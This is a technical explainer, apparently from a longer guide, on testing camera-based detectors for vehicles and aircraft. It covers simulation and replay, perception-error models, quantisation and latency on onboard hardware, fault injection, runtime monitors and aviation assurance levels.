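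Another approach includes the camera in the proof. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) represents the camera's view of a runway as a neural network, so the input to the proof is the aircraft's position instead of an image. This requires 68 neurons per pixel for each runway line, or about 4.5 million for one line in a 256-by-256 image. The calculated view contains lines but no clouds, shadows or worn paint.

A trained image generator can add more detail. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator produces images of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the vehicle's distance from them. The best tools proved eight of 21 properties and found counterexamples for 12. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so engineers would still have to show that these match what the real camera records.

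### From proved images to the operating conditions

A proof around one photograph doesn't apply to images of other streets or airports. In the runway study, the 97.2% share corresponds to 35 of 36 images, which suggests that the researchers left out four of the 40. All 36 show the same airport in clear weather, so they aren't a random sample of landings. Even if they were, the 95% upper bound on the share of landings without such a proof would be about 13%.

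Proofs can cover a much larger part of the operating conditions when a few numbers describe the whole situation. In VNN-COMP's aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Three tools settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. These properties cover ranges of encounters instead of small changes around recorded ones, but the proofs hold only if the five inputs are correct. If a camera-based detector supplies the inputs and misses the other aircraft, the proofs don't apply.

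## Simulation and closed-loop testing

Test scores and proofs describe a detector's outputs but not how the vehicle responds to them. Engineers can test the detector, tracker and planner together by replaying recordings, building artificial scenes or using a real vehicle, though each method misses different errors.

### From recordings to real vehicles

| Test | What is real | What is modelled or staged | Errors that cannot appear |
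|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Images, light and sensor faults | Nothing, but the vehicle always moves as it did in the recording | Those that follow from the system's own actions |
| Rendered scenes | The detector | Objects, light and camera | Those caused by anything the graphics leave out, such as dirt on the lens |
| Closed-loop simulation | The driving software | Images, traffic and vehicle motion | Those caused by sensor noise, brake delays or behaviour that nobody modelled |
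| Track or flight test | Vehicle, sensors and the day's weather | Other traffic, often with dummies as pedestrians | Those in weather or encounters that nobody staged |
| Silent operation | Traffic, sensors and weather | Nothing, but a human controls the vehicle | Those that follow from the system's own actions |

In silent operation, the system receives live images on a vehicle in service, but software only records what the system would have done. Nobody can label every hour of these recordings, so engineers can look for disagreements, such as moments when the driver braked hard and the system would not have. This search misses any pedestrian whom both overlooked.

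RoboticLab's *Validation Approaches*, a master's-level teaching text, recommends testing many scenarios with simplified sensors, repeating the riskiest with full sensor simulation, and then running a few on a closed track, using the same success criteria at every stage. However, a scenario that is dangerous only because of how it looks to the camera, such as a pedestrian in front of a similarly coloured wall, may seem safe with simplified sensors and never reach the later stages. Engineers should therefore also move a random sample of the seemingly safe scenarios to the next stage.

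### Why replay misleads

When engineers replay a recording, the system's decisions don't change the next image. Suppose a human driver approached a pedestrian at 14 m/s and began braking gently, at 3 m/s², 40 metres away. Engineers replay the recording to a system that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres, needs 0.5 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 6 m/s².

If the system had been driving, its late detection would have led to a collision. Without earlier braking, the car would still be moving at 14 m/s when it was 20 metres from the pedestrian. It would need 23.3 metres to stop, and would hit the pedestrian at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The late detection looks harmless in the recording because the recorded car has already slowed to 8.7 m/s by that point, and the system would need only about 11 metres to stop from that speed.

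Replay can also make a system look worse than it is. Kaul and colleagues point out that a planner in a closed-loop test can compensate for perception errors by replanning. A car that slows down when it is unsure has more time to recognise an object, but it can't slow down in a recording.

A replay is reliable until the system's commands would have noticeably changed the vehicle's motion. Engineers can use it to measure how far away the detector first finds a pedestrian, as long as the recorded driver hadn't yet reacted. Once the vehicle would have moved differently, they need a closed-loop test.

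### A half-second gap in detection

Suppose the same car is already tracking a pedestrian and should brake 20 metres away, with no further delay. It would stop after 16.3 metres. At exactly that moment, the detector loses the pedestrian for 0.5 seconds, or ten frames at 20 frames per second. The outcome depends on the tracker and planner:

| Response to the gap | Distance travelled before braking | Outcome |
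|---|---|---|
| The tracker correctly predicts the pedestrian's position, and the car brakes | 0 metres | Stops 3.7 metres before the pedestrian |
| The system waits for the detection to return | 7 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| The tracker drops the pedestrian and needs three new detections | 8.4 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |

The detector misses the same ten frames in all three cases, so its offline score wouldn't show the difference. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In this example, it would drop the pedestrian just before the detector recovered.

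*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports a similar effect for a car following another on a highway. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perceived scene for more than 0.4 seconds, the following car started braking an average of 0.6 seconds late, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected.

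Predicting an object's position through a gap in detections can introduce errors. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s stops at the start of a half-second gap, the predicted position will be off by 0.75 metres when the gap ends. That error may determine whether the planner treats the lane as clear. Setting a tracker to keep lost objects for longer also makes phantom objects persist.

### Testing the planner without images

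Rendering camera images and running a detector on each one takes a lot of computing power. A perception-error model avoids both. As *CoPEM* (2022) describes it, the model takes the simulator's true list of objects and returns the list that the vehicle would perceive:

1. Find the conditions that apply to each object, such as its position relative to the vehicle.
2. Decide at random whether the vehicle detects the object, using the detection rate for those conditions.
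3. Draw errors, for example in position, from a distribution for the same conditions, and add them to the true values.
4. Pass the resulting list to the planner.

*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that replacing lidar detectors with models of this kind in the CARLA simulator required less computation, and measures of the car's planning stayed accurate.

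The method only includes errors that someone has modelled. The model in *PEM* (2023), for instance, adds errors only to objects that exist in the scene, so it never produces a false alarm. A planner could pass every test with this model and still brake for phantom objects on the road.

Correlated errors are harder to model. If an error model misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, with each frame drawn independently, it will almost never produce the ten-frame gap in the example above. Suppose instead that a miss continues into the next frame with a probability of 90%, and that a new gap starts after 1.1% of frames with a detection. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but 39% of gaps last at least ten frames. Engineers should check that the error model reproduces the lengths of the real detector's gaps as well as its average miss rate.

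Missed detections also cluster in space. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) tested traffic lights that adapt to the vehicles that automated cars detect. The cars detected about as many vehicles on average with random misses as with realistic ones, but the realistic misses misled the traffic-light software more. A truck can hide all the vehicles ahead of it for a long time, so the software underestimates the queue.

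A neural network can learn more of these patterns from a real detector's output. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, trained such a network and found that it imitated modern detectors more faithfully than earlier error models did. They then used it to search for harmful errors, and the errors they found raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. As with other searches, this figure isn't a crash rate for real traffic.

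### Validating a simulator for perception

Engineers can validate a simulator for testing a detector by using matched scenes, as in the fog comparison described earlier. They rebuild recorded encounters in the simulator and compare the detector's misses, confidence scores and position errors on the recorded and simulated versions. To use the simulator to choose between detectors, they also check whether several detectors rank in the same order in simulation as on the real recordings.

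Matching averages aren't enough, because the detector may fail in different places. Suppose engineers rebuild 100 encounters in two simulators, and the detector fails in ten of the real encounters and ten of the simulated ones:

| Result | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in both reality and simulation | 8 | 1 |
| Fails only in reality | 2 | 9 |
| Fails only in simulation | 2 | 9 |
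| Passes in both | 88 | 81 |

Both simulators give the correct failure rate of 10%. But in simulator B, only one in ten simulated failures also occurs in reality, which is no better than picking encounters at random. It also passes nine of the ten encounters that fail in reality.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting a complete table of this kind. They reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real results. Of these, 132 compared simulation and reality directly, but only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They point out that better images may leave a vehicle's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test close to the braking limit.

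### One small car in four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports matched tests of two driving systems, using a small model car on indoor tracks. One system found obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and planned a path around them. The other used a neural network to steer directly from camera images. The tests covered pure simulation, real driving and two hybrids. In the first hybrid, the real car drove with simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, software added virtual objects to the real sensor data.

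On an easy track, both systems passed every run in all four kinds of test. The results differed on a harder track and in an unfamiliar room:

| Kind of test | Depth-sensor system, hard track: failures | Camera system, hard track: failures | Camera system, unfamiliar room: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Pure simulation | 0 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
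| Mixed reality | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation overestimated performance in some cases and underestimated it in others. To find the cause of the depth-sensor system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions. The system then passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from perception.

The real car hit the same obstacle in mixed reality as in real driving, but a different one when it was given simulated sensor data.

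The results also show why image similarity is a poor test of a simulator. The simulated camera images scored 0.21 for similarity to real ones, where 1 means identical, yet the camera system passed every simulated run on the easy track and failed every one on the hard track. Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, but most of their pixels came from the real camera.

The number of runs is small. If the depth-sensor system's four failures had fallen at random among the 16 real and simulated runs, all four would have occurred in real runs about 4% of the time. The researchers note that their simple simulator may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though the size of the problems may differ.

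### From a real flight to a simulated crash

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the Università della Svizzera italiana, uses recorded flights to make simulated drone tests more realistic. The tool first changes the size, position and angle of a simulated obstacle until the drone's simulated path matches a recorded one. It then searches for changes that bring the drone closer to obstacles.

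The real flight passed a cargo container in an empty car park. From one starting layout, the tool reduced the distance between the simulated and real paths from 6.87 to 1.14 metres, and from another, from 2.25 to 1.05 metres. On a second measure of path difference, the final values were 63.2 and 59.1, close to the 58.5 that the simulator's random variation produced between repeated runs of the same simulation.

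However, ten repetitions of the search produced different obstacles that led to similar paths. A matching path therefore doesn't prove that the simulated scene matches the real one. This matters for a camera-based detector, because an obstacle of the wrong size or angle gives it a different image.

For the second step, MazraehKhatiri started with a simulated drone that safely passed 3.36 metres from a building. The tool added another obstacle and adjusted it. In the resulting simulations, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. The experiment didn't start from the reconstructed car park, so it didn't test the full chain from a recorded flight to a new failure.

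MazraehKhatiri then adapted the tool for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics. The tool generated 429 tests to expose weaknesses in one experimental navigation program, which completed 40.3% of them. A newer program completed 71.2% of the same tests, though they targeted the older program. The newer program completed 68.3% of 422 tests generated to target it.

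Eight ANYbotics engineers rated the generated scenarios 4.3 out of 5 for realism. They considered the gap between simulation and reality manageable for finding faults in navigation software. Their main concern was perception, because the simulation lacked sensor noise and simplified the obstacles. Their assessment supports using such a simulator more for testing route planning than for testing a detector.

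### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Neural scene reconstruction could reduce the main weakness of replay. Software builds a 3D model of a scene from a recorded drive, then renders the camera's view from other positions. If the tested car brakes later than the recorded one, the software can render matching images. But if the car swerves into the next lane, the view may include the side of a van that was never filmed, which the software has to fill in without data.

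Other generative models turn simple simulator images into photorealistic ones or create new scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) warn that these methods can produce visual artefacts and invented content, take extra computing time, and don't correct errors in the simulated vehicle's motion. Labels also become unreliable when the generator adds or leaves out objects. If it leaves out a pedestrian who is in the scene description, a detector that correctly reports no pedestrian will be scored as missing one.

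Realism scores are weak evidence that synthetic scenes are suitable for testing. In the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 18 studies used scores that compare whole collections of real and synthetic images or videos. Like similarity scores for single images, these scores can stay high even when a child who should be in the scene is missing.

A more useful check is to leave some frames out of the reconstruction, render them from the finished model, and compare the detector's misses on the rendered and real versions. This tests only positions near the recorded path, so engineers need a second recording from the next lane to check the view after a lane change.

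### When simulated results transfer

A simulated failure is more likely to occur in reality if the simulator accurately represents the part of the system that caused it. If a planner still hits an obstacle when it receives the true obstacle positions, unrealistic images can't be the cause. If it avoids the obstacle when given those positions, engineers should test the detector on real images of the same situation. The model car's camera system failed five times in simulation on a track that it completed five times in reality, so developers who tried to fix those failures could have wasted their time.

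Once engineers reproduce a simulated failure with the real vehicle, they know it is real, even if the simulator is inaccurate in other ways. Vassilev and colleagues saw late detection and unstable confidence both in simulation and in two drives with a real car, and took this as confirmation that their simulated results reflect real performance. Two drives are enough to show that such failures can happen, but not how often the simulator misses a real failure.

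A simulated pass is weaker evidence because the simulator may lack an important cause of failure. Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't add that cause. If the depth-sensor system had passed 8,000 simulated runs instead of eight, the rule of three would have put its failure rate below 0.04%, even though the real car failed in half of its runs.

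## Testing the model on its device, with its runtime monitor

Developers usually train a detector on graphics processors, then convert it to run on a small onboard computer. The conversion can change the weights, the arithmetic and the timing, so engineers have to test the deployed model separately, even if the trained one passed every earlier test.

Cima and colleagues describe several levels of agreement between the trained model and the version on the onboard computer. The strongest requires identical outputs for every possible input. A weaker one allows a small difference for every input. A still weaker one limits only the average difference, so the onboard model could meet it and still miss a pedestrian that the trained model detects in one of 10,000 images. Proving the stronger levels of agreement is often impractical, so they suggest measuring performance directly on the onboard computer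 and investigating any differences from the trained model.

### How 8-bit numbers change detections

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, usually 8 instead of 32. Eight bits can represent 256 values. If these are evenly spaced from −6 to 6, each step is 12/255 = 0.047. A value of 1.00 is 21.25 steps from zero, so the computer rounds it to 21 steps, or 0.99. A value of 9 is outside the range, so the computer replaces it with the highest value, about 6.

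To choose the range, engineers calibrate the model by running it on sample images and recording the values that occur. A wider range cuts off fewer large values but makes the steps coarser. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a calibration failure in a detector that finds people in drone video. The standard calibration method smoothed the recorded ranges, which left out rare large values. These values set the size of the largest boxes, so the 8-bit model drew the boxes around the closest people too small. With a required IoU of 0.25, average precision fell from 0.702 to 0.361, and the software gave no error message. Calibrating with the full recorded range raised average precision to 0.694.

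A second failure appears in *CucumberVision at the Edge* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which ran a YOLO26 detector on small computers to measure cucumbers in a greenhouse. The detector's last layer outputs box coordinates of up to 640 pixels together with confidence scores between 0 and 1. The 8-bit version rounded both to multiples of 7.71, so even a confidence of 0.85 became zero and the detector found nothing in any image.

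Better calibration could not have solved this. Covering 640 pixels in 255 steps requires a step size of at least 2.5, and a confidence of 0.85 rounds to zero whenever the step size is larger than 1.7. The broken version was also the fastest on a Raspberry Pi 4, taking 793 milliseconds per image instead of 1,929, so it would have ranked first in a test of speed alone. Keeping the last layer at 32 bits restored the detections and brought the time to 1,406 milliseconds. The average error in cucumber length was then 1.12 cm, compared with 0.82 cm at full precision, but with only seven cucumbers this difference could be due to chance.

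Small rounding errors can change a model's output when a score is close to a threshold. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) found that quantised classifiers and search systems are most likely to change an answer when the two best scores are close. By the same reasoning, quantising a detector with a threshold of 0.30 is more likely to make it miss a pedestrian it had scored at 0.31 than one it had scored at 0.90. Distant and partly hidden pedestrians often have scores near the threshold.

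### Pruning, compilers and image preparation

Pruning removes weights or whole groups of weights that contribute little to the result. Developers usually train the remaining network further and may repeat the process several times. Cima and colleagues point out that each round moves the network further from the original, since it also changes the remaining weights. A pruned detector may have the same average score as the original but miss different objects.

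A compiler then translates the model into instructions for the device's processor and may change the order of calculations, which can change the result. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice has no effect. If the processor adds the two ones first, the result is 2,050. Most such differences are harmless. When Kaur and colleagues compiled their detector for 16-bit arithmetic on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, the boxes moved by an average of 0.69 pixels. The lowest IoU between an old and a new box was 0.946.

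But a model's other outputs can change more than its boxes do. The same detector also outlines each cucumber. Between a laptop and the Raspberry Pi, both using 32-bit numbers, the boxes had an average IoU of 0.994, while the outlines averaged only 0.823 and fell to 0.447 in the worst case. If a robot grips objects by their outlines, the outlines would need a separate test.

Image preparation can change detections even if the network stays the same. Suppose the training software shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels by averaging groups of pixels, but the device keeps only every third pixel. A thin pole could then disappear. Swapped red and blue channels or a different brightness scale can also affect every image. To find the cause of a difference, engineers can save the prepared image and the raw network output on both machines, then compare them step by step.

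### Whether compression makes bad images worse

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on an RTX 2070, a desktop graphics card. They used everyday photographs and added noise or blur. The table compares 32-bit models with 8-bit ones calibrated on clean images. The score is mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and each drop is relative to the same model's clean score:

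| Model size | Clean score, 32-bit / 8-bit | Drop in light noise | Drop in stronger noise | Drop in blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 / 0.333 | 24.5% / 29.4% | 59.3% / 60.6% | 13.1% / 13.2% |
| Small | 0.476 / 0.411 | 18.5% / 23.6% | 47.1% / 47.7% | 12.4% / 11.5% |
| Medium | 0.523 / 0.485 | 13.3% / 17.2% | 31.6% / 36.1% | 12.3% / 11.0% |
| Large | 0.535 / 0.508 | 12.0% / 18.4% | 29.7% / 30.0% | 11.6% / 11.7% |
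| Extra-large | 0.551 / 0.520 | 11.1% / 12.5% | 27.2% / 34.7% | 11.9% / 15.1% |

The 8-bit models lost a larger share of their score than the 32-bit models in all ten noise comparisons, but they also started from lower scores. In stronger noise, three of the five 8-bit models lost fewer points than their 32-bit versions. The nano model, for example, lost 0.201 points at 8 bits and 0.240 at 32 bits. For safety, a model's score in noise matters more than how far it fell, whether the fall is measured in points or as a share. In light noise, the nano model scored 0.235 at 8 bits and 0.306 at 32 bits.

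Some of the differences may come from the measurements. Karimov and colleagues also calibrated the 8-bit models on a mix of clean and degraded images. This reduced the large model's drop in light noise from 18.4% to 12.9%, but increased the medium model's from 17.2% to 22.0%. It reduced all three drops for the extra-large model, for example from 34.7% to 28.1% in stronger noise. Otherwise, the drops for the two versions of each model were almost the same. Repeated runs would show whether gaps of about five percentage points are real.

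Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, found that converting crowd-counting models to 8-bit had no consistent effect on how much accuracy they lost when images were corrupted. They tested 26 models on four datasets with 23 corruptions. Compared with the 32-bit version, the 8-bit version lost a smaller share of its accuracy in 60 of the 104 combinations of model and dataset and a larger share in 44, a split that could be due to chance. The share typically changed by 1.9 percentage points in either direction, compared with 0.04 for 16-bit versions. Developers therefore can't assume that a result for one 8-bit model applies to another. Hasan and Peng measured accuracy on a server's graphics processor and used the small Jetson Orin NX only to measure speed and energy, so the accuracy of the device versions remains untested.

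Using fewer than 8 bits may increase the risk. For simple linear models, *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) derives an extra error on shifted inputs that is proportional to 1/2²ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 would make this error 256 times as large. Detectors aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide. *Recti-Q* (2026) tested image classifiers for robots with 4-bit weights and found almost no loss on familiar data. When the visual style changed, however, one classifier lost 4 percentage points on sketches.

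### Comparing results by slice and by object

Averages can hide most of the damage from compression. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them far away at night. Before compression, the model finds 950, including 80 of those 100. After compression, it finds 945, including 65 of those 100. Overall recall falls from 95% to 94.5%, but recall for distant pedestrians at night falls from 80% to 65%.

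*MCAQ-YOLO* (2025) reports that reducing a detector to between 3 and 6 bits lowered mAP by 15–18% for people but only 4–6% for helmets, a difference it attributes to people's more complex shapes. Box size matters too. The calibration fault in the drone detector most affected the closest people, whose boxes are largest. On a road vehicle, a similar fault could make the nearest pedestrians the hardest to locate correctly.

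Engineers should also compare the original and compressed models object by object. If each misses 50 pedestrians but only 30 are missed by both, compression has caused 20 new misses without changing the overall miss rate. A person should look at these new misses, because they may share a cause, such as a faint outline or a position near the edge of the image.

### Latency and streaming accuracy

Latency is the delay between the camera taking an image and the system producing a result from it. A car moving at 14 m/s travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. In the 1,929 milliseconds that the Raspberry Pi takes per image, the car would travel 27 metres. That delay doesn't matter for a slow greenhouse robot, but it would make the detector useless for this car.

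Using fewer bits doesn't always reduce latency. In Karimov and colleagues' measurements, the 16-bit version was faster than the 8-bit version at every model size (2.2 milliseconds versus 2.6 for the nano model), although they describe the 8-bit models as the fastest. The 16-bit version also kept almost all of the original accuracy. Hasan and Peng found 8-bit models slower than 16-bit ones in 17 of 104 measurements on the Jetson. Models that needed many conversions between data formats tended to gain less speed from 8-bit arithmetic. In the models Hasan and Peng examined more closely, image preparation took most of the total time, so timing only the network would have missed the main cause of delay.

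Average latency can hide dangerous delays. If a detector takes 50 milliseconds for 99% of images and 300 for the rest, its average is 52.5 milliseconds. At 20 frames per second, a slow image comes about every five seconds, and a car moving at 14 metres per second travels 4.2 metres before the result is ready. Engineers should report high percentiles and the longest time observed. They should also include crowded scenes, because a tracker that compares every pair of boxes checks 45 pairs for 10 boxes but 44,850 for 300. The longest measured time isn't a guaranteed maximum, so a strict deadline also requires an analysis of the software and processor, and a safe response when a result arrives late.

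MLPerf, a widely used family of benchmarks with edge and automotive versions, measures how fast a computer runs specified models on specified data while meeting a minimum accuracy. The results help buyers compare computers, but they don't cover a particular vehicle's camera, tracker or brakes.

Processors slow down when they get too hot. Kaur and colleagues ran the Raspberry Pi without a fan for 30 minutes in a room at 21 °C. It reached 53 °C, well below its limit of 80 °C, and kept its full speed. If it always ran 32 °C hotter than its surroundings, it would reach 82 °C in a closed housing at 50 °C and slow down. A device test should therefore use the final housing and the highest permitted outside temperature. Power limits can also slow a device. The complete measurement took 2.44 times as long in the Jetson's 7-watt mode as in its 15-watt mode, although the results were identical.

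If the computer can't keep up with the camera, the software has to drop images or let them queue. Suppose images arrive every 50 milliseconds and each takes 80 milliseconds to process. After ten seconds, 75 images are waiting, and the result for the newest one will be six seconds late. Processing only the latest image avoids this backlog but slows tracking. A tracker that waits for three detections then gets the third 160 milliseconds after the first, instead of 100.

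Streaming accuracy accounts for these effects by comparing the latest available output with the true scene at that moment. For example, a pedestrian 20 metres away who is 50 pixels wide and walks sideways at 1.5 m/s moves about 150 pixels per second in the image from a stationary car. A box that fitted the original image perfectly has an IoU with the pedestrian's current position of 0.54 after 100 milliseconds and 0.25 after 200. A small, fast detector may therefore have higher streaming accuracy than a larger one that scores better on stored images. A tracker can reduce the error by predicting the movement.

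### Hardware-in-the-loop tests and fault injection

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real onboard computer to a simulated vehicle. The simulator sends camera signals to the computer, which runs the detector, tracker and planner and returns steering and braking commands. This can reveal problems that a desktop simulation would miss, such as late results, full memory and connection faults. The simulator has to keep running while the detector works. If it pauses until each result arrives, a detector that takes two seconds will appear as safe as one that takes 20 milliseconds.

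Engineers can use the same setup for fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. They can freeze a camera image, delay a message, slow down the processor or flip a bit in memory. A useful test goes through these steps:

1. Record the correct outputs and the vehicle's behaviour without a fault.
2. Inject one fault at a chosen place and time.
3. Note whether the output changes and whether the system detects the fault.
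4. Count silent wrong outputs, which are incorrect results without a warning, and check whether they lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. Flipping the last bit of the 32-bit floating-point number 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. With 8-bit numbers and a quantisation step of 0.047, a single flip changes a value by at most 128 steps, or about 6. Quantisation therefore limits the size of each error, although an error of 6 can still remove a detection.

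A fault in a weight affects every frame until the software reloads the model, whereas a fault in an activation, a temporary value that the network calculates for each image, usually affects only one frame. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) searches for the weight bits with the greatest effect and for dangerous moments to flip them, then runs the damaged model in a closed-loop driving simulation. The resulting hazards included unintended acceleration, lane departures and collisions.

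The study flips two bits at a time because common error-correcting memory can repair only one. Such memory is designed to detect two flipped bits, though, so a complete test should also check what the vehicle does after the memory reports an error. As with other searches for failures, the results don't give a failure rate. To estimate one, engineers need to test randomly chosen faults and know how often faults occur. If a random memory fault occurs once every 10,000 hours and 1% of these faults cause a silent wrong output, the system will produce a silent wrong output about once every million hours.

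### What runtime monitors check

Even a well-tested model will meet images on which it fails. A runtime monitor is a component that watches for signs of such failures during operation and triggers a response, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. Engineers use several kinds of check:

- **Out-of-distribution scores** estimate how much an image differs from the training data. Some are based on the model's confidence. Others come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data and should reconstruct unusual data poorly.
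- **Consistency checks** look for contradictions, such as a pedestrian who vanishes for three frames or whom the radar detects but the camera doesn't. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, also describe comparing a detector's boxes with the output of a segmentation model.
- **ODD checks** compare measured conditions, such as light, rain and speed, with the permitted ranges.

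*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) reports on an autoencoder that looks for anomalies in lidar data. Its accuracy was 90.2% on recordings with artificially added obstacles, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method. This would still be too low for an alarm that stops a car. If the monitor misclassified 10% of normal frames and 10% of abnormal ones, and one frame in 1,000 were abnormal, then at 20 frames per second it would correctly flag about 65 frames an hour and raise about 7,200 false alarms.

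### Testing a monitor against the model's failures

A monitor is meant to catch the model's dangerous errors, so engineers should test whether its alarms coincide with those errors. Suppose a car's detector fails in 100 of 10,000 encounters. The monitor raises an alarm in 80 of these and in 495 of the 9,900 encounters the detector handles correctly. The monitor therefore misses 20% of the failures, and only 14% of its alarms are justified. If every alarm triggered the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily in about one encounter in 20.

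The alarm also has to come early enough. The car in the earlier example needs 23.3 metres to stop, including the distance it travels in the half second before the brakes start to work. If the monitor needs five more frames to confirm a problem, the car travels another 3.5 metres. Engineers should count an alarm that comes too late for a safe stop as a missed failure.

Some safeguards take extra time on the images that are hardest for the model. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* recovers most of the classification accuracy lost to quantization by rerunning uncertain inputs at full precision. If the Raspberry Pi reran an image this way after running its working 8-bit detector, the total time for that image would rise from 1.4 to 3.3 seconds.

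Many tests of out-of-distribution monitors use images that are obviously unrelated to the model's task. A street detector's monitor may flag nearly every photograph of a kitchen, but a car's front camera will never record one. The detector is more likely to miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an ordinary street. The image as a whole looks normal, so a score for the entire image may barely change. Ranjbar and colleagues also warn that powerful autoencoders may reconstruct anomalies well, which makes the anomalies harder to detect.

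The monitor makes the opposite error when it raises an alarm on an unusual image that the detector still handles correctly, such as a street with colourful festival decorations. To measure both errors, engineers need a separate set of the deployed model's real misses and correct detections, including cases with small objects, partial obstruction and gradual changes in light. They have to choose the monitor's threshold before using this set. After any change to the detector, they should test the monitor again, because the new version may fail on different images.

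### When the detector and monitor fail together

A monitor adds little protection if the cause of a detector's error also misleads the monitor. This can happen in the drone system by Jafari and colleagues, which first estimates the camera's movement and removes it from the video. A detector then looks for people in the remaining motion, and a second network checks over about half a second whether each object moves like a human.

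Both networks rely on the same estimate of camera movement, so if that estimate is wrong, parts of the background appear to move in both inputs. The researchers expected the networks to fail for nearly independent reasons, so that the combined rate of false alarms would approach the product of their separate rates. In 4,200 frames without people, the detector produced 0.34 false alarms per frame, and the second network removed only about half of them, leaving 0.165. A lenient threshold may partly explain this, but the result does not support multiplying the two error rates.

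When the system had to select its own target in videos without people, it locked on to a false one about 720 times an hour. This figure doesn't apply to normal use of the intended product, in which an operator selects the person first.

A different type of sensor can remove some shared causes of failure. Pikoulis and colleagues describe an infrared camera as a fallback when an attack disrupts the ordinary one. But the two cameras may still share a power supply, a computer or a dirty window. Engineers can test for such links by blocking the window, overheating the computer or adding an error to the estimate of camera movement. They then count how often the detector fails and the monitor raises no alarm in the same encounter.

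## Aviation: evidence for certification

An aviation authority has to approve any detector that affects an aircraft's safety before the aircraft can carry it. The more harm a failure could cause, the more evidence the authority requires. Aviation has a long-established way to decide how much evidence conventional software needs, and engineers have spent several years adapting it to neural networks.

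### From the severity of a failure to an assurance level

Engineers first list the ways in which a function can fail, called failure conditions, and rate the effect of each on the aircraft and the people in it. The severity determines how often the failure may occur. It also sets a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must work. For large passenger aircraft, the usual values are:

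| Severity | Effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
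| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The rules for small aircraft are more lenient.

The severity of an error depends on the aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) analyses a camera system that guides a light aircraft towards a runway. It rates wrong guidance without a warning as major if a pilot can look out of the window and correct the approach, but as catastrophic if there is no pilot, because the error could lead to a crash. The guidance function therefore needs level C in the aircraft with a pilot and level A in the one without.

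The study assigned level D to the runway detection function, even for an aircraft without a pilot, because the aircraft could switch to another landing method if detection failed. That reasoning covers a missed runway but not another object mistaken for one. In the study's fault tree for the piloted aircraft, locking on to the wrong object is one cause of wrong guidance. Wrong guidance could be catastrophic without a pilot, so level D looks too low unless an independent check catches the error. The study included the pilotless case only as an example.

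### Why software has no tested failure rate

Showing that a catastrophic failure occurs at most once in a billion hours would take 3 billion flight hours without one, by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete them. Even showing that major failures stay within their limit would take 300,000 hours, and a change to the software could restart the count.

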